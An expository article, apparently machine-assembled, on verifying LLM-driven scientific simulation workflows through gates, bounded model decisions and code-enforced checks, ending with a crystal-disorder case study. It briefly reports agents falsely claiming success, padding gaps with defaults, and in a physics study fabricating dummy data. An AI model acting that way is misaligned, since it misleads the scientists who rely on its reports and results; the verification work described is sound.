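# Verifying scientific workflows that use language models: bounded judgment and task-specific tests

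## Pipelines, agents and verification

Scientists and engineers run computer simulations to predict how a physical system will behave, such as a steel beam under load or air flowing past a wing. A simulation usually runs as a pipeline, a fixed sequence of programs in which each program's output becomes the next one's input. People have traditionally made the choices that need scientific judgment, mostly before the pipeline starts or after it stops. Some research groups now let a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue a given text, make a few of those choices inside the pipeline. A result can then reach its user without anyone having looked at the decisions behind it, so the software needs built-in checks to catch mistakes that a person might once have noticed.

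### An ordinary pipeline

An engineer wants to know the temperature along a metal rod, one meter long with insulated sides, once the temperature has stopped changing. A heater keeps the left end at 100 °C, and the right end loses heat to air at 20 °C. The engineer writes an input file containing the rod's shape, how well the metal conducts heat and what happens at each end (the boundary conditions). If the engineer wanted to know how the temperature changes over time, the file would also need the starting temperatures (the initial condition). A program called the solver reads the file and computes the temperatures, and a post-processing step turns them into a plot or a single number.

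The physics is based on a conservation law, under which a quantity such as energy or mass can move from place to place but cannot be created or destroyed. Once the rod has settled, the heat entering at the left must equal the heat leaving at the right. Applied at every point of a body, such a law becomes a partial differential equation (PDE), which relates a quantity to its rates of change in space and time. Nobody can write down an exact solution to most PDEs that matter in engineering. The finite element method approximates the solution by dividing the body into small pieces, assuming that temperature varies in a simple way within each piece, and solving the resulting algebraic equations for the temperatures where the pieces meet.

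The rod is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose the metal conducts 50 watts per meter per degree, and the air removes 50 watts per square meter for each degree that the rod's right end is hotter than the air. If T is the temperature at that end, conservation of energy requires 50 × (100 − T) = 50 × (T − 20), so T is 60 °C. The temperature falls in a straight line from 100 to 60.

Simulations of materials often work at the scale of atoms. These simulations rely on an interatomic potential, a function that gives the energy of a group of atoms, and the forces on them, from their positions. Researchers fit machine-learning potentials to the results of quantum-mechanical calculations, and the fitted potentials run far faster than those calculations.

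People using this machinery choose which physical effects to include and how finely to divide the body, and they judge whether the final plot looks right. *The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era* (2025) describes the traditional workflow as a state machine, in which the current stage and the incoming data fully determine the next stage. That makes runs reproducible but limits their ability to adapt. *Agentic programs as an emerging form of scientific software* (Lim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this limit with a search for the crystal structure of a compound of tungsten, molybdenum and boron. A genetic algorithm, which builds new candidates out of the best earlier ones, found a more stable structure than a previous study had reported, largely because a machine-learning potential let it try many more candidates. The algorithm had no step for reasoning about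 the previously reported structure, whereas a researcher could have noticed that it was layered and gone straight to different ways of fitting metal atoms between the layers.

### Models, agents and harnesses

A single call to an LLM takes in text and returns text. An agent, in the definition of *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), wraps one or more such calls with external interaction: the model might ask for a simulation, receive the output and then choose the next step. The software that makes this possible is the harness. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, requires four elements of it. A loop alternates between reasoning, action and observation. Tools let the model read and change something outside itself. Context management selects what text the model receives at each step, and control mechanisms limit and check what it does. Without the loop, the system answers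 once and stops. In the coding product Claude Code, for instance, Claude is the model and Claude Code is the harness. (The same word also names software that puts models through a set of test tasks and scores them, which is a different thing.)

The control mechanisms matter most for scientific use. An agent that hits an obstacle may falsely report success, and de Macedo calls an instruction not to do so the weakest control. Ordinary code that inspects the state of the files or the calculation does not rely on the model's report.

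Unlike ordinary programs, agents can also make different decisions when given the same input. An LLM builds its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how likely the software is to pick less probable tokens. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable token, which ought to make the output repeatable.

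In practice, a model run at temperature zero often gives different outputs for the same input. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change that order. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and all the later text depends on that choice. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that attributes the inconsistent output of nearly all hosted models mainly to varying server load, which changes the batch size. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that, across ten evaluations of each agent configuration, the share of tasks solved still varied at temperature zero. For one combination of model and harness, the variation was larger at zero (1.2%)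 than at 0.6 (0.7%).

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested whether agents make the same decisions when a task is repeated. Six models each attempted 19 office-style tasks ten times, using simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same request. On a scale where 1 means identical, consistency across runs was 0.87 for the order of tool calls and 0.69 for the arguments passed to the tools. The models are now old and ran at temperature 1.0, so the figures do not describe current systems, but the difference between the two scores is still useful. Varying arguments did not predict failure in these tasks, where the differences were often trivial, such as "Alice" against "alice". This finding probably does not carry over to simulation, where an argument may be a physical quantity such as a metal's conductivity.

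So the differences worth comparing between two runs are those that affect later steps. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) formalize this for software development in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*. They list the properties of a result y that later steps use, and call these π(y). Two results y and y′ count as equivalent if π(y) = π(y′), however differently the model arrived at them. The process accepts a result only if π(y) satisfies conditions that people fixed before the run. This kind of check, which a result must pass before the workflow continues or delivers it, is called a gate. A gate limits which of the model's decisions can have consequences, but it does not make those decisions repeatable, because two different results can both pass.

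### Writing code once and deciding at every run

People use LLMs in scientific computing in two ways. In the first, a model writes a program, someone tests it, and the program then runs unchanged without the model. Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Compiled AI*, compare this to a compiler, which translates a program once, before use. In the second, the model takes part in every run, like an interpreter that works through a program's instructions each time. The agentic programs that Lim and colleagues propose are of the second kind because a model makes some of the decisions during each calculation.

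Where the compiler can do the job, it uses fewer tokens over repeated runs than calling a model each time. In a test on 400 function-calling tasks, Trooskens and colleagues used about 9,600 tokens to generate code and none afterward, which matched the total for calling a model every time after about 17 uses. A second test, on extracting information from 5,680 invoices with poor scans and inconsistent layouts, required some understanding of each document, so they fixed the sequence of steps in code and called the model only to read the fields. These are business tasks, and several of the researchers work for a company in the field, but a scientific pipeline can combine fixed code and model calls in the same way.

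The uses differ in when the model acts, and writing code can belong to either one. An assistant that writes a new analysis script for each dataset is making run-time decisions, even though its output is code. In *It's not the Language Model, it's the Tool*, Adamidis, Katrisioti and colleagues (2026) gave four platforms the same prompt and the same measurements of light emitted by a semiconductor, four times each. The three commercial platforms either changed their numbers and methods from run to run or failed to produce a valid analysis. In the fourth, the researchers' own system, the model could only choose a tool and its settings. The tool contained one scientist's procedure as fixed code, and the results were identical every time. Four runs are few, and identical results can still be wrong, because a tool that fits the wrong part of the spectrum will do so on every run.

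The two uses therefore call for different testing. A mistake in fixed code recurs under the same conditions, so once a test exposes it, someone can fix it permanently. A run-time decision can be right on one run and wrong on the next with the same input. Earlier tests therefore give only statistical evidence about a new result, and a gate has to check that result itself.

### Verification, validation and an earlier question

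Computational scientists had a vocabulary for checking simulations long before LLMs. *Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics* (Oberkampf and Trucano, 2002) distinguishes verification, which is "primarily a mathematics issue", from validation, which is "primarily a physics issue". Verification checks whether the program solves its equations correctly, by comparing its solution with a known one, either an exact formula or a highly accurate numerical result. Validation checks whether those equations describe the world correctly, by comparing the solution with experimental data.

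For the rod, verification means confirming that the solver gives 60 °C at the right end and that any error shrinks as the elements get smaller. Validation means heating a real rod and measuring it. Verification should come first, because two errors can cancel and make a faulty program agree with experiment. Neither can prove a complex program correct in general. Oberkampf and Trucano state that both assess only the cases tested, and the exact solutions that verification relies on exist mostly for simplified problems.

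Verification and validation both presuppose that the input file states the intended equations, as Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*. When a language model writes the file, this needs to be checked first. They study MOOSE, an open-source finite element platform whose input files list the terms of the equations one by one. If the file gives no condition for a boundary, MOOSE normally allows no flow through that boundary. Suppose a language model writes the rod's input file and leaves out the line about heat loss to the air. The solver then treats the right end as perfectly insulated and reports 100 °C along the whole rod, which is 40 degrees too high at the right end. It still converges without difficulty, and energy is conserved because no heat enters or leaves.

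This is a silent failure, a run that finishes without warning and gives a plausible but wrong result. A person might question the flat temperature profile, but a pipeline that checks only for convergence would return it. Such errors are common. When Song and colleagues had three LLMs write inputs, between 41% and 60% of the runnable ones departed from an expert's version of the problem.

A fidelity check compares the input or output with the specification, the explicit statement of the equations, conditions and parameters that the user wants. Verification could be said to cover this check already, since Oberkampf and Trucano count mistakes in input files among programming errors, and the definition they adopt requires a program to represent its developer's conceptual description accurately. A separate name is still useful because verification in practice tests a solver on standard problems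 whose input files are known to be right. A solver can pass all of these tests and still receive a bad input file later. This matters more when a model writes the file, because the model may have misread the user's request, whereas an engineer writing the file knows the intended problem.

Software engineers generally use "verification" more loosely, following a definition from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, to mean checking that the product of one development phase meets the requirements set by the previous phase. Writers on LLM agents often use the word even more loosely, for any check on a model's output. A paper can therefore report that an agent's results passed verification even if nobody compared them with a known solution.

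### When nobody knows the answer

Every test needs a way to tell right output from wrong, which software testers call a test oracle. In *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), Elaine Weyuker pointed out that for some programs no oracle exists or using one would take too much effort. These include programs written to find an unknown answer, as much scientific software is. An engineer can work out the rod's temperatures by hand, but simulates a new turbine blade because its temperatures aren't yet known.

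Testers then look for partial substitutes. Weyuker discussed the pseudo-oracle, a second program written independently from the same specification. If the two programs disagree, at least one is wrong. *Writing scientific code using agents*, a guide from the Fred Hutch cancer research center in Seattle, suggests a similar comparison between a fast program and a slow version simple enough to be obviously correct. It also recommends checking facts that must hold whatever the answer is, such as the number of gene sequences a pipeline should return. Testers can use a conservation law in the same way. The guide also warns that models tend to write code that fills gaps with default values so that the program keeps running. This suits a web server, but in a data analysis it can hide an error that would otherwise be visible.

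A gate that substitutes for an oracle can accept wrong results or reject correct ones, so evaluating it takes two numbers. The detection rate is the share of wrong results that the gate rejects, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct results that it rejects. The detection rate is not enough by itself, because a useless gate that rejects everything would have a perfect one. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, apply both criteria to tests that LLMs write for finite element code. A test succeeds only if it accepts a correct reference program and rejects the faulty versions prepared for it.

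Suppose a pipeline produces 200 results, 160 correct and 40 wrong. Its gate rejects 30 of the wrong results and 8 of the correct ones.

| | Gate rejects | Gate accepts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 wrong results | 30 | 10 | Detection rate 75% |
| 160 correct results | 8 | 152 | False rejection rate 5% |

The user receives 162 results, and 10 of them, about 6%, are silent failures. That last figure depends on the pipeline as well as the gate. If w is the share of results that are wrong before the gate, d the detection rate and f the false rejection rate, the share of delivered results that are wrong is

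w(1 − d) / [w(1 − d) + (1 − w)(1 − f)].

With the same gate and only 2% of results wrong initially, the share falls to about 0.5%. The formula assumes that the detection rate stays the same, but it may change because a gate catches some kinds of error and misses others. A gate that checks only the energy balance would always accept the rod with the missing boundary condition. Measuring either rate requires knowing which results were right, so developers estimate the rates on problems with known answers. Users who rely on these estimates for a new problem assume that its errors will resemble the old ones.

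## Which decisions to give the model

A gate can test a model's decision only if its designers know where in the workflow the model makes it and what a valid answer looks like. Such a decision is a bounded judgment. The designers leave it to the model at a named point and fix in advance what information the model receives, what it may do and what form its output takes.

Suppose someone asks for the temperature along the metal rod and describes its right end as "open to the room". The pipeline has to turn those words into a boundary condition. Its designers could give the model the description and three options (a fixed temperature, perfect insulation or heat loss to the air) and have it return the name of one. Choosing correctly takes some understanding of language and physics, so they use a model for that step and code for everything before and after it.

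### Agentic programs

Lim and colleagues use the term agentic program for scientific software that takes full responsibility for one defined task and has four features. First, it combines fixed algorithms with LLM decisions. Second, its responsibility is narrow, so developers can specify its inputs, tools and outputs in advance and write checks for that task. Third, it matures as developers turn failures found in use into lasting rules, tests or code. Fourth, once mature, it runs without a person in routine use and delivers either a checked result or an explicit statement that it has none. They present the combination as their contribution and acknowledge that the individual features are not necessarily new.

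Other uses of language models in science either rely on a person to check the results or make checking much harder. An interactive assistant answers one request at a time, and the person using it judges each answer. A supervised agent carries out a series of steps but stops for a person's approval. In both cases the person may catch an error that no gate covers. An open-ended "AI scientist" chooses its own hypotheses and experiments. Many outcomes could count as success, so nobody can write complete acceptance criteria beforehand. An agentic program also runs unsupervised, but its developers limit it to a much smaller task so that they can check the result.

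Lim and colleagues keep in code whatever people can reduce to explicit rules, and give the model the underdetermined choices, those for which nobody can fully specify the right course in advance. This division doesn't depend on how capable the model is. Converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, for example, belongs in code because a one-line formula is always right, while even a good model occasionally gets it wrong.

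### Four grades of authority

This rule covers which decisions to give the model, but not how much freedom it should have in making them. That freedom can range from entering a single number to changing the course of the whole calculation, and more freedom makes checking harder.

A model has the least authority when it only fills in parameters. Developers can define the permitted values in a schema, a machine-readable description of what a tool accepts, and ordinary code can then reject a negative conductivity or a word where a number belongs. A schema won't catch a value that is permitted but wrong, such as 40 for a metal whose conductivity is 50. A fidelity check can catch this error by comparing the model's entry with the user's request, but only if the user stated the conductivity.

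A model with somewhat more authority chooses among listed procedures. *ChatSpatial* describes such a system for spatial transcriptomics, which measures gene activity across a piece of tissue. The field has more than 60 computational methods, and the model selects from tools whose schemas the developers have already validated. Because the list is finite, developers can test every procedure before anyone uses it. The model may still apply a sound procedure to the wrong problem. *CyberNeuro* (2026) presents a workbench for brain images and clinical data that uses a version of this design, described as "LLM-routed but tool-deterministic". After each run, code confirms that the expected files exist and that the tool did not fall back on demonstration data.

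A model that writes an executable specification, such as a simulation input file, can produce an unlimited number of different outputs. Developers cannot test them all in advance, so the program has to check each new file for valid structure, physical plausibility and agreement with the request.

A model has the most authority when it can redirect the workflow, by switching to another procedure or repeating an earlier step with new instructions. DeMARS, Lim and colleagues' program for disordered crystals, lets its model do this and also write specifications. Redirection makes the route vary between runs, so a check attached to one step may never run. The final gates therefore have to apply whichever route the model took, and code has to limit the number of retries. In *CyberNeuro*, a repair can introduce only commands that developers have registered, and the validator checks every revised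 action before it runs.

### The case for less authority

Several groups would let the model decide less. In the strictest design, from Guntupalli's *Deterministic Execution Frameworks for Hybrid Symbolic–Probabilistic Computational Pipelines* (2026), the model decides nothing. Fixed rules search contracts for particular clauses, and the model only explains the findings. The findings were identical on every repeated run. When Guntupalli instead had a model extract them in a format enforced by a schema, three runs gave three different outputs for each of six contracts. The model ran at a temperature of 0.7, which encourages variation, but the test still shows that a schema fixes the form of an answer without fixing its content. However, on 85 synthetic contracts the rules raised 14 false alarms and missed five clauses, because the wording differed from anything the rules covered.

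Adamidis and colleagues call the design of their light-emission tool "typed mediation". The model reads the data D and the request, then picks parameters x that the schema allows. The tool T computes the result R = T(D, x). Apart from rounding, which changed one digit in one run, repeated runs agree only if the model chooses the same x each time, and a restrictive schema makes that likely.

Most of the work went into finding out what T should do. The researchers asked the doctoral student who owned the analysis thirty questions, and seven of the answers contradicted their first version of the tool. For example, the student fitted a different shape of curve and accepted a looser fit than they had assumed. The student was following rules that nobody had written down, although the choices had looked like expert judgment. After the corrections, the tool matched a key exponent from the student's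 manual analysis to within 0.02 and did about two weeks of work in minutes. Adamidis and colleagues expect less benefit where a researcher is still exploring and has no settled procedure to encode.

A tool can receive valid parameters and still be the wrong tool for its place in a workflow. Strickland, Vijeta and colleagues (2026), in *Talk Freely, Execute Strictly*, give the example of a pipeline that loads a dataset, trains a model on some of its columns and uses that model to design a new material. Each call can satisfy its own schema even if the columns don't exist in the dataset, or if the trained model predicts different properties from the ones the design step needs. The paper proposes schema-gated orchestration, in which nothing runs until the entire workflow, including the connections between steps, passes validation. The language model keeps conversational authority, which means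 it interprets the request, asks questions and proposes actions. The validated schema has execution authority, which means it determines what runs. *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* (2026) divides the work similarly. Its model translates a research question into a structured statement of intent, and code then fully determines the workflow.

The proposal grew out of interviews with 18 industrial research experts from nine companies and one independent consultancy. The experts wanted to describe goals in ordinary language and swap methods quickly, but they expected any computation that entered the scientific record to be stable and repeatable. One chemistry team contrasted proper organizational science with "playing with a chatbot". The interviewees may be unusually keen on machine learning, because all were recruited through the customer relationships of Intellegens, which employs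 most of the study's researchers. Strickland and colleagues have not yet tested the design in use. They acknowledge that it can run only the tools in its registry, which is a problem at the frontier of research. They also acknowledge that checking against a schema does not show whether a method suits the science.

*Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares rules written in code with the same rules written in a prompt. In its system, an expert's program fixes the sequence of steps, and the model handles bounded tasks inside some of them. The system was tested on travel planning, where an itinerary must satisfy many constraints. On 100 tasks, three rival agents received all of the system's rules as text. The best of them scored 24.5 for satisfying constraints, against 37.2 for the system that enforced the rules in code. The size of this gap is doubtful, because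 the paper's main results imply a score of about 71 for the same system on what should be the same measure. The direction of the gap is easier to believe, because an agent given the rule "visit each restaurant only once" can still break it, whereas code can remove visited restaurants from the list.

Code enforces only the rules someone wrote into it. The blueprint focused on commonsense rules, and 54% of its plans satisfied all of them, compared with 31% for the best rival. It did slightly worse than that rival on the user's explicit requirements, such as a budget (39% against 42%). Qiu and colleagues also found that the advantage narrowed on simulated science experiments that required discovery, because no fixed procedure could specify the steps in advance.

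Fixing the order of the steps also helps little if the model is free to do each step however it likes. In *Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents*, Gendreau-Distler, Ho and colleagues (2025) automated a measurement of Higgs bosons decaying into two photons. Snakemake, a workflow manager, ran the steps in a set order, and within each step a model wrote and ran its own code, with up to five attempts at correction. Over 219 trials with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the code matched a reference solution in 58% of trials for preparing data, 88% for separating signal from background and 74% for sorting events into categories. In 41 of the 93 failed data preparations, every event had a weight of zero. In another 15, the model had made up dummy data. The team could recognize these failures because they had reference solutions, which a new analysis would lack.

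### An experiment on dividing the work

The most direct evidence on which decisions to give the model in a simulation workflow comes from Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi's *Reliability by Architecture* (2026). They used GEOS, an open-source simulator of underground fluid flow and rock deformation, on carbon dioxide storage problems. A GEOS input file can use roughly 275 element types and nearly 3,000 attributes, and the permitted syntax changes between releases. They divided the work as follows.

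| Stage | Language model | Fixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Finding examples | Searches for reference files when automatic retrieval finds only weak matches | Retrieves and ranks reference files; assembles current documentation |
| Building the mesh and input file | Chooses a strategy for the geometry; writes parts that no construction rule covers | Sizes the mesh; assigns materials to regions; converts units; builds the parts that rules cover |
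| Setting up the physics | Extracts the requested parameters from the description | Calculates initial states and well controls; checks them against physical limits and the request |
| Repairing failures | Diagnoses the failure from the log; proposes a local edit if no known fix applies | Applies known fixes; checks every edit; limits retries |
| Running and checking | May write a summary | Runs GEOS; tests the results |

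To find out which parts of this arrangement mattered, they removed the parts and added them back one at a time. The first test problem follows a plume of carbon dioxide already in the rock, and the second has one well that injects carbon dioxide and another that removes fluid. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the input files for ten attempts at each problem in each of four configurations, 80 attempts in total. An attempt counted as accepted if the simulation finished, passed its physics checks and matched the request, with no repairs after a failure.

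| Configuration | Structurally valid files | Accepted, plume | Accepted, two wells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without documentation | 5/20 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| Documentation, examples and instructions added | 20/20 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| Normalization also added | 20/20 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| Synthesis also added | 20/20 | 10/10 | 10/10 |

Normalization is code that tidies the model's file, for example by correcting references between its parts. Synthesis is code that calculates quantities that follow from the request and writes them into the file. Documentation fixed every structural problem but produced no acceptable simulation. The simulations improved sharply when code computed the initial state of the rock and the pressures in the wells.

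The reason lies in what a structural check examines. It confirms that the file uses permitted elements and attributes in permitted places, so it accepts an initial pressure whether or not the number is right. The request called for atmospheric pressure at the top of a region five kilometers thick and, below that, the pressure of a standing column of brine. Pressure p increases with depth z according to

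dp/dz = ρ(p, T) g,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and ρ is the brine's density, which itself depends on pressure and temperature T. The correct values come from adding up the weight of the brine from the top down, using the same description of the fluid that GEOS will use.

The well pressures depend on that result. The request limited the injecting well's pressure to less than 1.2 times the initial pressure in the surrounding rock. At a depth of 2,500 meters, if brine weighs 1,000 kilograms per cubic meter throughout, the rock pressure is about 24.6 megapascals and the limit is 29.6. If brine weighs 1,050 kilograms per cubic meter, the limit rises to 31.0. An injection pressure of 30 megapascals exceeds the first limit but not the second, so nobody can judge it from the number alone. Without synthesis, all ten plume attempts had the wrong initial pressure and temperature. Nine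 of the ten two-well attempts broke the required relation between well and rock pressure, and the other failed a pressure limit before the simulation started.

Under Lim and colleagues' rule, code rather than the model should have calculated these quantities, because they follow from a known equation. A newer model might get them right by writing and running its own calculation, but it would rewrite that calculation on every run, when the code could be written once and reused.

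To test normalization separately, Taverniers and colleagues took 20 files that the model had written with documentation and ran each with and without normalization, leaving synthesis on. All 20 passed with normalization, but only 9 passed without it. The 11 failed runs all stopped before the first time step. Nine of the two-well files lacked a calculation of regional pressure that the synthesized well controls needed, another two-well file listed the wrong number of mesh regions, and one plume file defined the same material component twice. Normalization without synthesis gave 0 passes out of 20, so neither kind of code was enough alone.

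A smaller test used OpenFOAM, an open-source program for fluid dynamics, on a heat-transfer problem that needed 56 consistent input files. Even with a complete working example, the model produced only about 43 files per attempt, and none of its five attempts ran. Once code filled in the missing files from templates, all five ran and passed their checks.

These results show what the added code contributed on two GEOS flow problems that Taverniers and colleagues had used while developing it. The result of 20 out of 20 therefore does not estimate performance on new problems, and even for these two, the 95% confidence interval extends down to about 84%. The same team wrote both the code that sets the pressures and the checks that test them, so the checks would not catch a misunderstanding common to both.

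### Repairing one line at a time

Letting a model make repairs also lets it redirect the workflow, which can do damage. During development of the GEOS system, regenerating a whole input file to get rid of some warnings did clear them, but it also removed the event that drove the solver. The simulator then exited without taking a time step.

Taverniers and colleagues responded by limiting what a repair may change. When an existing input file supplied by a user fails, code first looks for a known fix. If there is none, the model receives the request, the file and the error messages, and proposes one edit. The edit must name the exact attribute or element to change, and it may delete an element only if nothing else refers to it. Code applies the edit to a copy, checks that the required content is still there and only then reruns the simulation.

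They tested this by planting three defects in working files: a broken reference to a well control, a missing table whose values appeared in the request, and a broken reference to a solver. Each defective file ran once with repair disabled and once with it enabled. All three failed without repair and passed after the model made one edit to each. In the solver case, the repaired simulation matched the original pressures, stresses and displacements in all 495 comparisons. Two valid files passed under both settings, and the model left them unchanged.

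Three defects chosen to suit the repair procedure cannot show how often it would succeed in general. All three also stopped the simulator, which gave the model an error message to work from. A silent failure produces no error message, so repair can begin only after another check finds the problem.

### When a plain search does better

Some choices have no formula but still don't need judgment. For example, an engineer often cannot calculate in advance how fine a simulation's grid should be, but can run a scan that tries a series of settings until the result is accurate enough.

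*SimulCost* (Cao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with such scans on 11 simulators of fluids, solids and plasmas. The models had to choose a single setting, such as the grid spacing or the time step, that met an accuracy target with little computation. They succeeded on the first guess in 45% to 62% of tasks, depending on the model. With up to ten tries and feedback after each one, they succeeded in 66% to 81%, but on average they used 1.5 to 2.7 times as much computation as the scan, counting only the simulator runs.

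One cause is that models tend to choose settings cautiously. Suppose the computation a run needs grows with the cube of the number of grid points along each side. Runs with 25, 50 and 100 points use 1, 8 and 64 units, or 73 in total, while a single run with 200 points, chosen to be safe, uses 512. Cao and colleagues found that models tended to pick values that worked but wasted computation. Even when a model only supplied the starting point for a search algorithm, success rose by 8.6% but the computation required doubled.

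The models did use less computation than Bayesian optimization, a statistical search method, and they slightly beat the scan on some unusual solver-specific settings when the accuracy target was loose. The models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact ratios are probably out of date. Cao and colleagues recommend letting the model call a scan as a tool instead of searching by trial and error itself, and this advice does not depend much on the exact ratios.

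### A test for each decision

These experiments suggest four questions to ask, in order, about any decision in a workflow.

1. **Can someone write down the rule or calculation?** If so, it belongs in code, however well the model performs it. It is worth interviewing the people who do the work before answering no.
2. **Can a standard search find the answer at an acceptable cost?** If so, code should run the search, and the model can at most decide when to call it.
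3. **Can the designers fix the model's inputs, its allowed actions and the form of its output?** If not, they should break the decision into smaller ones or leave it to a person.
4. **Would a check on the same run detect a harmful wrong choice?** If not, the program should ask the user or decline to deliver a result.

A decision that passes all four questions can go to the model, with only the authority needed to make it. Lim and colleagues are more permissive on the last question. They accept that gates cannot validate every judgment, and ask that the program test whatever consequences it can compute and record the evidence and reasoning for the rest.

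For the rod, converting units follows a rule and choosing the element size is a search, so both stay in code. The model can turn "open to the room" into one of three boundary conditions, because a fidelity check can compare its choice with a specification that the user has confirmed. But if the user mentions only a light breeze, a reasonable rate of heat loss might be anywhere between 10 and 50 watts per square meter per degree. The rod's right end would settle at about 87 °C with the lower rate and 60 °C with the higher one. Energy balances in both cases and both temperatures look plausible, so the program has to ask the user for the rate.

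## A worked case: disordered crystals

Lim and colleagues built DeMARS to show how bounded judgments and gates work together in a complete program. It takes a file describing a disordered crystal, in which the atoms do not repeat in exactly the same pattern everywhere, and produces one specific arrangement of atoms that a simulation can use. Code carries out four of the eight steps, and a language model carries out the other four, which involve interpreting the disorder.

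### From average positions to individual atoms

Crystallographers work out the structure of a crystal by scattering X-rays or neutrons off it. They record the result in a crystallographic information file (CIF), which describes a small repeating block called the unit cell. For each position in the cell, the file gives the element found there and its occupancy, the share of such positions across the crystal that hold an atom of that element. A position listed as 65% iron and 35% titanium holds iron in some cells and titanium in others, but the file doesn't record which. As *Classification and statistical analysis of structural disorder in crystalline materials* (Antypov, Collins and colleagues, 2025) explains, X-ray and neutron measurements average over the whole crystal, so they cannot show whether the atom in one position depends on its neighbors.

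Density functional theory (DFT), the standard quantum-mechanical method for materials, needs a definite position for every atom, so it can't directly handle a site that is 65% occupied by iron. Researchers can avoid choosing an arrangement by putting an imaginary average atom at each mixed position, but *Learning Crystallographic Disorder* (Jakob, Walsh and colleagues, 2025) points out that this ignores how particular neighbors interact. The paper also examined 219,719 entries in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main collection of experimentally determined inorganic structures, and found that 47% are disordered. Ignoring disorder can mislead a search for new materials. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Crystal Structural Prototypes* (2026), some computer-predicted ordered structures that researchers counted as new correspond to disordered materials that were already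 known.

A simple program can often handle the disorder by joining several unit cells into a larger block, or supercell, and distributing the elements at random in the right proportions. One oxide of iron and titanium has 12 mixed positions per cell. Iron fills 65% of them, which would be 7.8 atoms. Five cells together have 60 mixed positions, which take exactly 39 iron and 21 titanium atoms. *LacMaterial* (2025) applies this method to candidate battery materials. For each one, code generated 1,000 random arrangements, kept the 50 with the least clustering and averaged their energies. The supercell for the top candidate had 768 atoms.

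Random filling usually works if the only disorder is different elements sharing positions, called substitutional disorder. Antypov and colleagues found that 59% of disordered compounds have only this kind. The others have positions that may be empty, or pairs of positions too close together for atoms to occupy both, so filling one position can restrict what goes in another.

Suppose a crystal has 20 pairs of positions, each position has an occupancy of 0.5, and the two positions in a pair are too close together for both to hold an atom. A program that decides each position independently gets a given pair right half the time, and all 20 right about once in a million attempts. With the rule "fill exactly one position in each pair", it succeeds every time, so the difficulty is working out the rule.

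### Charge balance as a rule for placing atoms

Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a compound of calcium, thorium and fluorine, Ca0.82Th0.18F2.36. It is a variant of calcium fluoride, CaF2, in which thorium has replaced 18% of the calcium. A calcium ion has a charge of +2, a thorium ion +4 and a fluoride ion −1. For each metal ion, the average positive charge is

0.82 × 2 + 0.18 × 4 = 2.36,

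so the crystal needs 2.36 fluoride ions per metal ion to be neutral. This is the amount in the measured formula.

The CIF lists this fluorine at several partly occupied positions. Some are the normal fluorine positions of CaF2, and others are interstitial, in the gaps between the normal ones. Antypov and colleagues single out the same compound because its conflicting positions form an extended network instead of separate pairs. A list of pairs therefore cannot express the rule.

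Charge balance suggests a different rule. A block with 50 metal ions would contain 41 calcium, 9 thorium and 118 fluoride ions. With only calcium as the metal, it would need 100 fluoride ions, so each thorium ion accounts for two of the 18 extra. Lim and colleagues infer that the extra ions belong at interstitial positions associated with the thorium, where they offset its additional charge. A program can then place two fluoride ions at these positions for each thorium ion and search only the arrangements that satisfy this rule.

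The arithmetic determines how many extra ions there are but not where they go, since the block would be neutral wherever the 18 ions were placed. Putting them near thorium is a hypothesis based on chemistry, which the program has to test later.

### The eight steps

DeMARS stands for De-averaged Minimal Atomistic Representation System. Lim and colleagues ran it with the language model Claude Sonnet 5 in two roles, an analyst that makes the decisions during construction and a reviewer that criticizes the finished result. They had refined the program on more than 800 other files.

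| Step | Carried out by | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Code | Extracts the evidence from the CIF, including positions and occupancies |
| 2 | Model (analyst) | Interprets the disorder and writes a specification for building structures |
| 3 | Code | Builds supercells, generates candidate arrangements and calculates their energies |
| 4 | Model (analyst) | Examines the energies and either accepts the candidates or tightens the specification and repeats step 3 |
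| 5 | Model (analyst) | Classifies the mechanism behind the disorder |
| 6 | Code | Runs the gates |
| 7 | Code | Assembles a machine-readable record of the result |
| 8 | Model (reviewer) | Looks for faults in the record without seeing the analyst's earlier conversation |

The analyst has the most freedom in step 2. Its specification sets the size of the supercell, the positions to merge or treat as mutually exclusive, and the compositions to aim for. The analyst can also change the procedure. For example, files based on X-ray data often leave out hydrogen and other light atoms, and the analyst can ask for these to be restored before construction begins. If the general-purpose engine cannot follow the rule the chemistry requires, the analyst can ask for a custom construction.

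In step 3, code relaxes each candidate, which means moving its atoms until the forces on them nearly vanish. It uses SevenNet, a universal machine-learning potential (one fitted to cover most elements) that Lim and colleagues' group developed. The spread in the resulting energies can indicate whether the specification is missing a rule. For the iron-titanium oxide, the energies of the random arrangements had a standard deviation of only 1.0 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom. This suggests that the energy hardly depends on which positions hold iron, so random filling needs no further rule. The small spread also fits the original measurement, made at 1,373 kelvin, where the two metals would readily mix. DeMARS delivered the random arrangement with the lowest energy.

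Lim and colleagues describe two safeguards in this design. First, code supplies the facts that the analyst interprets and later tests the consequences of that interpretation, so the model doesn't produce the numbers it reasons from or certify its own output. Second, the program treats each specification as a hypothesis that computation can contradict. The analyst has to refine the specification if the structures built from it are inconsistent or their energies look wrong.

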